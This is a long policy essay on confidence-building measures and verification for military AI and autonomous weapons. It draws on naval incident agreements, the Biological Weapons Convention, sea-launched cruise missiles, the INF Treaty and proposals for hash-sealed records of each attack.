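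Every year, naval officers from both countries met to review the previous year's incidents and complain about particular captains and pilots. They worked with little publicity and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other contact stopped. In 1985 John Lehman, then Navy secretary, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

Relations had also improved for much of the 1970s, so Lehman's word does not prove that the agreement caused the decline. The agreement also could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were sailing through waters that the Soviet Union claimed, and the agreement covered only the high seas.

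The naval agreement worked better than most promises, for reasons that had little to do with goodwill. Whenever a captain broke a rule, the crew of the other ship could see and photograph it, so the navies needed no inspectors. Following the rules also revealed no secrets, because a ship can stay out of another's way without showing anyone its radar software.

The most important reason may be that a navy lost little by holding back when the other side did not. A captain who stopped aiming guns at Soviet ships was hardly worse off if Soviet captains kept aiming theirs. In the game described earlier, a navy valued holding back alone at 0 and needed to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival before it would hold back. If it instead valued holding back alone at 1.9, just below the 2 it gets when neither side holds back, it would need to be only about 9% sure, so the agreement could start with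 very little trust.

The United States and China already have a version of this. Their officers hold working-level talks on maritime safety twice a year and discuss typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to 24 Chasa's *САЩ и Китай проведоха преговори за морска сигурност в Хавай* (2025). Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules of behaviour for such encounters. China complained in its statement afterwards about American reconnaissance close to its coast. Soviet officers also had many complaints, and their talks with the Americans were partly meant for airing them.

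### Applying its logic to military AI

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also discussed marking autonomous vehicles, sharing testing standards and keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner asked which steps on AI would count as costly signals. They distinguished public commitments, which are damaging to abandon, from investments such as test facilities, which a state pays for at the start, and from continuing burdens such as long-term verification.

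Marking is the measure taken most directly from maritime practice. An uncrewed boat under its own control could show a particular light or flag, or broadcast a radio signal, so that nearby captains would know not to expect a human reaction. This would make honest mistakes less likely. But a breach would be hard to spot, because sailors can see that a boat has no light but not whether a program or a distant operator is steering it.

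States might also falsely signal that a vessel is autonomous to frighten other ships away, since nobody can reason with a machine. They would have a reason to hide real autonomy too, because a rival might be more willing to seize a boat with nobody aboard if it considered that a minor offence. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea while the ship that had launched it was nearby, and returned it five days later.

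A better rule would apply to every uncrewed vessel, whether a person or software controls it. The vessel would have to keep clear of other ships and not point weapons at them, and its owner would be responsible for anything it did. A Chinese captain could see a breach without knowing anything about the vessel's software, and the American navy could not excuse the breach by blaming that software. An obvious place to start would be the carrier group that Hung Cao announced in October 2026, which includes an uncrewed vessel.

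States could also easily notify each other of tests. The 1972 agreement already required warnings about dangerous activities at sea, and governments could extend this to live trials of autonomous boats and drone swarms. Other states would have a fair chance of noticing a large unannounced trial, but almost no chance of noticing a test on a computer, where most of the work on a targeting program happens. Rivals would therefore learn from notifications when to keep their distance, but very little about what the weapon can do.

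The incident channel has progressed further than the other measures, but in September it still had no starting date, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας* (2026), and the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. Such a channel might have helped in spring 2026, when American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship. American officers could have asked Beijing about the cargo before sending anyone aboard. They would not have had to believe the answer, and asking would have warned the ship, but the delay might have given somebody time to ask where the report had come from.

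A communication channel is useful only if both sides answer it. Beijing suspended its hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries would need the hotline most in a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2023 they agreed to restore it, but they made little use of it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

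There has been some progress since then. In August 2026, Adm. Paparo met the Chinese general in charge of the command facing Taiwan. In early November the two defence departments held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreements.

The US and Chinese governments say they intend to try exchanging test standards. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Unusually, each side benefits from such an exchange even if the other is dishonest about everything else. The US Navy, for example, has reason to want Chinese drones to identify ferries correctly.

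But a state that learns how its rival tests a weapon may also learn the conditions in which nobody has tested it, and an attacker would look for weaknesses there. Better testing would also make Chinese weapons more effective, and Trump has said that he does not want to open up American technology. States will probably find it easier to exchange general methods, such as how to report failures, than results from any particular system.

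Publishing weapons reviews would bear most directly on human control. Both countries review the legality of new weapons, so they could at least publish who conducts the review, what questions reviewers ask about human approval, and whether they can stop a project. In Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's terms, this would be a public commitment that is embarrassing to abandon. It would still be fairly easy to fake, because a government could publish an admirable procedure and ignore it, and outsiders might find out only if they captured a weapon that should have failed review. Publishing a rejection would be more convincing, particularly if the rejected weapon had been expensive and popular with commanders.

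### Do such measures prepare for verification or reward cheats?

Supporters can point to Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, but let the host decide whether to invite observers. In 1986 the Stockholm Document lowered the threshold and added compulsory inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provided for inspectors at missile bases. By then the two sides had spent a decade arguing about what counted as a manoeuvre and what an announcement should contain, and inspectors need answers to such questions.

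The UN experts' description of an autonomous weapon could become useful in the same way. Five years ago the parties had no agreed text defining the subject. If American and Chinese officers also reviewed incidents involving uncrewed vessels every year, they would build a shared record of what these vessels do and learn which accounts the other side's evidence contradicts.

Notifications may not have led to inspections in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and his willingness to accept inspections may explain the Stockholm agreement and the missile treaty better than ten years of notifications do. The Incidents at Sea Agreement never led to inspections of ships and was not meant to. A state that refuses inspectors today may still refuse them after a decade of meetings.

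Critics object that voluntary measures restrain only states that follow them honestly. If the US Navy marks its autonomous boats truthfully and publishes its reviews, while the PLA marks nothing and publishes false reviews, China learns about American weapons and reveals nothing about its own. American journalists and auditors add to this imbalance, because they are more likely to expose an American breach than anyone is to expose a Chinese one. Paparo's fear of holding back alone applies fully to these measures.

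Human Rights Watch had a different objection to voluntary measures. It argued in 2021 that they would clear the way for widespread development and use of autonomous weapons. A government that has signed a declaration can claim to be acting responsibly while it builds whatever it likes, and other states may feel less urgency about a treaty. This argument has some merit, since the United States did offer a code of conduct as an alternative to negotiations. But the consensus rule has done more to prevent a treaty than any code has. Russia opposed new law without offering a substantial voluntary alternative.

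Human Rights Watch preferred a treaty negotiated outside the convention, as the landmine and cluster munition treaties had been. Russia and the United States could not veto such a treaty, but they probably would not join it either, since neither joined those two.

Which side is right depends on the measure. Rules about conduct at close range are safe to adopt first, because a victim sees any breach and an honest navy gives up almost nothing by complying. Crisis channels are nearly as safe, as long as nobody treats a reassuring message as proof. Publishing reviews and test results is riskier and makes more sense as an exchange, in which each side releases a little and waits to see whether the other does the same. General pledges such as the Shenzhen understanding do little harm by themselves, but they become dangerous if a commander relies on one and leaves a ship less well defended.

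The working group that already reviews encounters between American and Chinese ships could add uncrewed vessels to its rules at its next meeting, without a treaty or a summit. Within a few years, each navy would have its own record of how the other's uncrewed vessels behaved around its ships.

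## Why is restraint in military AI hard to verify?

Sailors can see whether an uncrewed boat keeps its distance from their ship, but not whether it would wait for a person's approval before firing. Governments have had mixed results when trying to verify other things they could not observe directly.

### Five difficulties

Many limits on AI, such as a rule that the boat must wait for approval, can't be seen from the outside. Limits on battleships were much easier to check. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the great powers' largest warships without any inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that these ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could easily spot them.

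A state can also change software after an inspector leaves. Under the INF Treaty, the Americans and Soviets destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, and replacing them would have required a factory. A navy that deleted a forbidden program in front of inspectors could reinstall it from a copy that evening and delete it again before the next visit. The inspection would be good evidence only of what was installed while the inspectors were there.

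Much of the technology has civilian uses. Nvidia, whose chips were found in the Zaporizhzhia drone and others like it, also supplies chips for cars and factory robots. Aircraft posed a similar problem after the First World War because factories that made airliners could switch to making bombers. The great powers never agreed on limits for air forces. Monitoring chips and data centres might help with the largest AI models, but a small drone needs very little computing power.

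Small weapons are harder to count than large ones. The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, whereas Russia and Ukraine build drones by the million. Random sampling would help if inspectors could reach the whole stock. If 1% of a country's drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But a state that meant to cheat would keep those drones away from the inspectors.

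Finally, a crew can break a rule about how a weapon is used within minutes. Suppose a treaty let ships fire automatically at missiles but never at crewed boats. A captain under attack by a swarm of boats could widen the target list, and the other side might learn of it only from survivors. Engagement logs, which are protected records of who or what authorised each attack, could reveal the breach later but not prevent it.

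### How likely does detection have to be?

A government that is tempted to cheat can compare what it would gain with what it would lose if others found out. The threat of detection should deter it if:

**chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating**

Suppose a navy would gain 10 from secretly removing human approval and lose 40 if caught. A detection chance above 25% is enough to deter it. If its rivals would respond so weakly that it would lose only 12, the chance has to be above about 83%. If it would lose less than 10, even certain detection would not deter it.

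Some opponents of arms control think that states usually face few consequences for violating agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is true, better sensors will not help much, because the main problem is how governments respond to the evidence.

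A state also has to detect a rival's violation early enough to respond. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 30% chance of discovering a secret project in any given year. If the project is a battleship that takes five years to build, they have an 83% chance of finding it before it is finished. If it is a software change that takes a week, the same inspectors and spies have less than a 1% chance.

Coe and Vaynman include the speed of arming in a more exact condition. In their model, one state might secretly try to arm while another watches. If we leave out the discount on future benefits, the first state will comply when:

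**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k**

Here λ is the chance that the secret effort to arm succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the state would lose if the deal collapsed, G is its gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment for trying to arm, and the right side is the temptation to try.

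With made-up values of 40 for S, 100 for G and 2 for k, a state with a 20% chance of quick success will comply if the chance of detection is at least 31%. If its chance of quick success rises to 30%, the chance of detection must be at least 57%. Software is usually quicker to change than hardware, so agreements about software need closer monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman's model may be too optimistic about AI, because they assume that everyone learns immediately when a state has succeeded in arming. They reason that the state would want to show off its new weapons when bargaining. But a navy that had removed human approval from its weapons might prefer to say nothing until a war began. If success stayed secret, and other states were as likely to detect it as they were to detect a failed attempt, the chance of detection needed in the first example would rise from 31% to 45%.

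The model leaves out false alarms, but Coe and Vaynman note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to keep, since a state that expects punishment even if it complies has less reason to do so. AI weapons malfunction, and a drone that attacked without permission because of a fault could look exactly like one whose owner had broken a promise.

### The transparency–security trade-off

None of this explains why states don't allow more inspections. A state with nothing to hide could open every base and computer to its rival. Coe and Vaynman show that if this openness did not weaken the state militarily, a deal would always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring.

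Openness usually puts a state at a military disadvantage. An inspector who visits a base to look for forbidden weapons also learns where the doors are, what else is inside and how well it is guarded. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose an agreement needs at least a 60% chance of detecting cheating, but any access that raises the chance above 40% would also show a rival how to defeat a ship's radar. No level of access satisfies both sides, so they reach no agreement, even if both would have kept it.

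The trade-off is worse when the forbidden thing is small, quick to make or similar to something permitted, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also worse when other secrets are kept in the same place. Both conditions apply to a warship's automatic mode. To check its limits, an inspector might want to read the software that also determines how the ship detects missiles, which ones it shoots first and how many it can handle. A Chinese officer who had read it would know how many missiles to fire to overwhelm the ship's defenses.

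Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can mislead both sides. Saddam Hussein had suspended his chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected him personally, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved Saddam's palaces or security services. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

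States may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of some war materials were dangerously low, and its safety depended on other countries not knowing. A military that has boasted about its AI might refuse inspectors because much of that AI does not work.

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq, the conventional arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is important. It is harder to show that the trade-off was decisive in each case. A government that does not want an arms limit can always say that inspections are too dangerous, so even if historians find many memos in which officials said this, the memos may not reveal the real reason.

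### Which uses of AI are hardest to check?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to predict where the trade-off between verifying restraint and protecting secrets will be severe. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the uses look alike, monitoring has to be more intrusive. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes more secrets.

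Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies by how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how integrated each technology is in the military and the civilian economy. Long-range missiles became distinguishable and had a narrow role, and the superpowers limited them. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb, but it is isolated enough for states to accept inspectors. Warships are widely used but easy to recognise, so states could use intelligence to monitor limits on them. Technologies that were both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology, fell into a "dead zone". The only agreement covering any of these technologies was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

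AI as a whole seems to belong in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control it to face insurmountable challenges. But armed forces use AI in very different ways, and a rough classification of five of these uses does not put them all in that zone.

| Use of AI | Can outsiders tell it from civilian use? | How integrated is it? | Main obstacle to checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that drafts plans and intelligence reports | No | Very highly | Both detection and exposure of secrets |
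| Small drone that chooses its own targets | Rarely, since many parts are commercial | Highly | Both |
| Automatic missile defence on a warship | Yes | Highly, since it shares the ship's radar and computers | Exposure of secrets |
| Large uncrewed ship with missile launchers | Yes, if the launchers are visible | Moderately so far | Fairly small for counting ships, large for checking their software |
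| Software that assesses warnings of a nuclear attack | Mostly | Little, since it has one narrow role | Exposure of a few extremely valuable secrets |

The table also shows the limits of the two variables. Nuclear warning software has a narrow role, which should make inspection safer, but few governments would let a rival near it. The missile defence has no civilian equivalent, yet an outsider cannot tell whether it is in automatic mode. The difficulty in verifying promises about human control is often in distinguishing a permitted military use from a forbidden one, which Vaynman and Volpe's first variable does not measure.

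Their forecast about AI also goes beyond their data. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, and much military AI does just that. They had only five examples in the dead zone. Their argument is a good reason to expect difficulty, but "insurmountable" is too strong for this evidence.

States can also make one use of a technology easier to tell from another. In 1964 a proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger, so American analysts could tell them apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement that followed, while Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to the changes in the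 rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, a navy could make its promises more believable by using visibly different equipment for weapons that need a person's approval.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, member states promised not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but they created no agency to inspect them. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

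The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and also made medical products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

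All the terms in the detection condition favoured Soviet cheating. Fermenters for vaccines can also grow anthrax, so the chance of detection was low. Soviet leaders thought the weapons were worth having, and the Security Council was unlikely to punish the Soviet Union. The leaders also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating, so Nixon's example did little to restrain them.

Inspectors might have made the programme harder to hide, but states have never agreed to send any. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of declarations and visits, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing American biological defences and companies' trade secrets. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, and here the more open country refused.

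Like fermenters, software can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. But restraint looks harder to secure in AI than it was in biological weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were of much military use, so the United States lost little by giving them up. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, by contrast, expects autonomous weapons to be central to everything American forces do.

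### Cruise missiles at sea: the Navy refuses inspectors

In the 1980s the US Navy was loading its ships with nuclear and conventional Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Navy planned to have about 3,400 long-range cruise missiles at sea by the mid-1990s, of which just over 750 would be nuclear. The Soviet Union proposed limiting each side to 400 nuclear missiles. The United States replied that nobody could reliably tell the nuclear missiles from the conventional ones.

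Thomas (1989), in *Verification of Limits on Long-range Nuclear SLCMs*, considered inspections of ships, submarines and factories as a way to verify limits on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. But the U.S. Navy opposed any arrangement that would let Soviet officials inspect its ships. It also refused to confirm or deny which ships carried nuclear weapons, because many foreign ports did not want those weapons. An article published by the Naval Submarine League, a group that supports the American submarine force, argued that the Navy should certainly reject Soviet inspectors aboard its submarines.

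On 5 July 1989, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences took a team of American physicists aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea to test what radiation detectors could do. One of the ship's launchers held a missile with a nuclear warhead. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990), neither the American nor the Soviet government had ever knowingly let outsiders bring such a precise radiation detector so close to one of its warheads.

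The Americans placed the detector on the launcher, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. Their hosts allowed ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer was there to enforce the limit. Cochran (2011), the project's American organiser, admits in his first-hand account, *The Black Sea Experiment*, that the team got about 24 minutes by adding time for "setup and calibration". The readings clearly showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the materials used in nuclear weapons. A Soviet helicopter with a different kind of detector picked up the warhead from up to 76 metres away.

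The experiment also showed the method's limits. Two of the seven detection attempts failed, including one with a large detector on a vessel alongside the cruiser. Shielding could hide a warhead, and so could a nearby reactor, such as those on many submarines and aircraft carriers. The Slava's missile was in an exposed launcher above the deck, which made its warhead about as easy to detect as one at sea could be.

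Cochran's group had shown that inspectors could detect a warhead on a cooperative ship, but a treaty needed more than that. The physicist and former astronaut Sally Ride and two colleagues went further in an article that year, arguing that existing technology could check cruise missiles without excessive intrusion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Difficulty of Warhead Detection Is Disputed*.

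The Navy had reasons besides technical doubts for resisting limits. The United States was ahead in these missiles and had little reason to limit them. *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles*, a 1989 master's thesis by a US Navy officer, found no technological barrier as such to verification and recommended that the Navy instead base its case against limits on the missile's operational usefulness. In December 1989 Gen. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Cochran that tactical nuclear weapons should stay at sea because there was no effective way to verify their removal. He added that storing them ashore did not suit naval operations and that reloading them in a crisis might alarm others.

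In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union settled for declarations. Each would announce every year how many long-range nuclear cruise missiles it planned to deploy at sea, up to 880. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* describes these declarations as only politically binding and notes that 880 was more than any existing or planned American stock, so the limit did not constrain American plans.

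In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would remove all tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and Mikhail Gorbachev soon made a similar pledge. Both sides carried out the withdrawals over about two years, without a treaty or inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles*, a 1992 study for Congress, concluded that no practical monitoring system would find secret stockpiles or small secret deployments, though monitoring could force a cheater to use hidden facilities. It also concluded that the United States would have great difficulty detecting preparations to load the missiles illegally.

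Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that promises can work without verification. The pledges succeeded where years of argument about inspections had failed. But neither side had much to gain from cheating by then, because the Cold War was ending and both governments wanted fewer of these weapons. The United States and China, by contrast, are both trying to deploy AI faster.

A promise about automatic mode would be even harder to check than a promise about nuclear warheads. In both cases, the weapon looks the same from the outside whether or not the promise is kept. But a warhead emits radiation, which a detector on a passing helicopter may pick up, while a program emits nothing that reveals what it is allowed to attack.

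### The INF Treaty: watching the factory gate

During the INF negotiations in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

The two sides then found an easier way to learn what they needed. The most difficult site was a factory at Votkinsk. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars.

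*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history, explains how inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night, but could never go inside. They weighed and measured every railcar large enough to carry a banned missile and used an imaging system to find the dimensions of the missile in its canister. An SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, and an SS-25's was 3.07 metres. Eight times a year, the Americans could also choose a canister at random and have it opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former rocket motor plant in Utah.

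These measures were part of a much larger system. Between 1988 and 2001 the two sides carried out 1,391 inspections and eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

The INF Treaty was easier to check because it banned whole classes of land-based missile, whatever their warheads. Inspectors didn't need to know what a missile carried, since even one SS-20 was a violation, whereas negotiators discussing sea-based missiles had argued about how to tell nuclear Tomahawks from conventional ones. The parties gave up useful conventional missiles in exchange for a rule that inspectors could check with a scale and a measuring device.

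The INF Treaty still failed. Its inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) announced, and Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how Russia first tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

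American intelligence detected Russia's violation of the INF Treaty without inspectors, but Washington responded slowly. Press reports date the first American concerns to 2008. Washington raised them with Moscow in 2013, accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, by which time Russia had deployed several battalions of the banned missile. This supports the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint about weak responses, although the Obama administration was patient because it wanted Russia to resume complying with a treaty that the administration still considered useful.

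Shortly before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended, Russia displayed the canister of a missile whose range was in dispute to foreign officers. The Americans stayed away because looking at a canister would not show how far the missile could fly. Displaying an autonomous drone would have the same problem, since visitors could examine all its hardware and still not know when it would require human approval. Russia later promised not to deploy such missiles first, but no other country had the right to check, and Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate range missile moratorium* reports that it has since dropped the pledge.

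### How information barriers work

At Votkinsk, inspectors confirmed that a missile was not an SS-20 without learning how the SS-25 worked. An information barrier does something similar with electronics. It lets an instrument examine a secret object but shows the inspector only the answer to a question that both sides have agreed in advance. For a nuclear warhead, the process goes roughly like this:

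1. The two sides agree on a question, such as whether a container holds more than a certain amount of plutonium.
2. A detector inside a sealed case measures the radiation from the container.
3. A simple computer in the same case compares the measurement with the agreed threshold.
4. The device shows a green light for yes or a red light for no, and erases the measurement.

The Black Sea experiment shows why raw measurements have to stay hidden, since a state cannot easily know what a clever rival will learn from them. Fetter and colleagues concluded that their readings revealed no sensitive information about the warhead's design. Cochran later learned that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had compared the readings with a library of American warheads and inferred the warhead's general type. He doubted that this harmed Soviet security,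 but Russian weapons laboratories disputed his team's view that such measurements were harmless.

American and Russian laboratories later built prototypes of such barriers and found that getting both sides to trust the device was harder than making the measurement. The host fears that the device will secretly record data, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass. One solution is to build several identical devices from simple parts. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle.

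A similar device could check software. It might calculate a digital fingerprint of the program on a ship, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and compare it with the fingerprint of an approved version. The inspector would learn whether the two matched without seeing the program. But both sides would first have to agree that the approved version required a person's permission, and somebody would have to examine it to confirm that. The device would also have to read the program actually controlling the weapons, rather than a harmless copy on another computer.

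A neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied can serve as a human version of the barrier. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle. But both sides have to believe that the inspectorate is honest and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that.

### Can narrow limits still work?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth accept that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible because the technology has so many civilian uses, but they think states could still prohibit or regulate particular uses. Although software is generally difficult to check, some limits may be easier to verify than others.

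Historically, the limits that worked best covered large objects that took a long time to replace and that inspectors could check without seeing much else. States could look for similar limits on AI weapons. For example, they might agree to put no missile launchers on uncrewed ships. They could look for launchers by satellite and from passing ships, and because a large ship takes years to build, a rival would have time to react.

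Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could also escape the dead zone by regulating what they do with a technology instead of what they own, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement did for warships. Vaynman and Volpe admit that under this approach, other states can respond only after the damage is done. That is acceptable for a near-collision but much less so for a surprise attack.

Limits that are easy to check tend to ban more than states are willing to give up. A ban on launchers would cover remotely controlled ships as well as those that choose their own targets, just as the INF Treaty covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. In an extreme example from Coe and Vaynman, the great powers between the world wars could have made limits on tanks and trucks easy to verify by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but nobody would have accepted such a ban.

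The US Navy may well think a launcher ban gives up too much, because its acting secretary has been looking forward to having more guns at sea on uncrewed vessels. The ban also wouldn't help verify the promise officials make most often, that a person will approve every lethal attack.

Satellites could not fully verify even the launcher ban, because some modern launchers fit inside ordinary shipping containers. The two sides could forbid containers on the decks of large uncrewed ships, or let inspectors open a few at random each year, as the Americans did with the missile canisters at Votkinsk.

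## How could human control over a weapon be checked?

Inspectors who open a shipping container can learn whether a ship carries missiles, but not whether a person decides to fire them. Evidence about that decision could come from the weapon's design, wreckage, the pace of a campaign, or records made during an attack. Records are the most promising source, but a state has to start keeping them before it comes under suspicion.

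### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered a treaty that would ban weapons that choose their own targets but allow remotely controlled ones. They thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They proposed checking each attack afterwards instead.

Their scheme depends on a hash, the kind of digital fingerprint described earlier for a ship's software. A file's hash changes if anyone alters the file, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A state can therefore give inspectors the hash of a secret video without showing them the video. If it later offers them a doctored version, that version's hash will not match the one they already have.

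For an armed drone flown from a console, the scheme would work like this:

1. **Identify the people.** The operator and the responsible commander each have a personal code, perhaps in a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. **Record the decision.** The console saves what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. **Seal the record.** When the operator orders the attack, a recorder calculates a hash of the last stretch of the record and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because both sides know exactly how it works. The state keeps the record itself.
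4. **Connect it to the weapon.** The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the drone, which separately detects the shot and notes when it happened. The order has to come before the shot.
5. **Lodge the hash with others.** Inspectors from an international organisation visit periodically to collect the hashes and check the boxes.
6. **Open the record if someone questions the attack.** The state hands over the record, and the inspectors calculate its hash again. If it matches the one they hold, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

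Altmann (2024) added in *Verification Is Possible* that the state could hand over the record months later, when it would no longer help an enemy. Inspectors could also pick attacks at random instead of waiting for complaints.

### What 60 records could prove

Suppose a navy makes 2,000 drone attacks in a year and 5% of them lack human approval. If inspectors open 60 attack records at random, the chance that all 60 attacks were approved is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. The inspectors would therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. Opening 60 records would work almost as well if the navy had made 20,000 attacks and the same share lacked approval.

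Inspectors need a larger sample to detect rarer breaches. If only 1% of attacks lacked approval, inspectors checking 60 records would have a 45% chance of finding at least one such attack, and they would need about 300 records for a 95% chance.

The calculation depends on the records being true and complete, but a hash proves only that nobody has changed a record since the glass box sealed it. A program could choose the target and issue the command while a sergeant sits at the controls. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The personal keys and the video make forgery harder. So does the timing, because a forger has to finish before the record is sealed and cannot tailor it to a later accusation. If forgeries still fooled inspectors half the time, the inspectors' chance of catching a breach with 60 records would fall from 95% to 78%.

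Missing records are a bigger problem. If the navy never logged its 100 unapproved attacks, inspectors could open all 1,900 existing records and find nothing wrong.

They could avoid this problem by sampling attacks instead of records. They would use craters, satellite images, wreckage and the other side's casualty reports to list attacks, then choose 60 and ask for the record of each. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that weapons without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which would make violations easier to deny. If a treaty required a log for every attack, a missing log would itself be a violation.

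But the accused state could say that the crater came from an artillery shell or somebody else's drone. Gubrud and Altmann propose that states register every remotely operated weapon and fit it with a glass box, so that inspectors could compare the shots it fired with the orders its console sent. This would reveal a registered drone that fired without orders, but other states would have to find a secret stock of unregistered drones through intelligence or wreckage.

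### What the logs would miss, and what they would cost

Many drones explode when they attack, which would destroy a glass box aboard. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station just before impact, but an enemy may be jamming the link. The station would then have only the data that arrived before the link failed. That is enough if the operator has already picked the target and the drone only steers itself the last few hundred metres, but not if the drone goes on to search for a target by itself. A logging rule would therefore in effect forbid drones that search for targets after losing the link. Supporters of a ban would welcome this, but an army facing heavy jamming might refuse the rule because of it.

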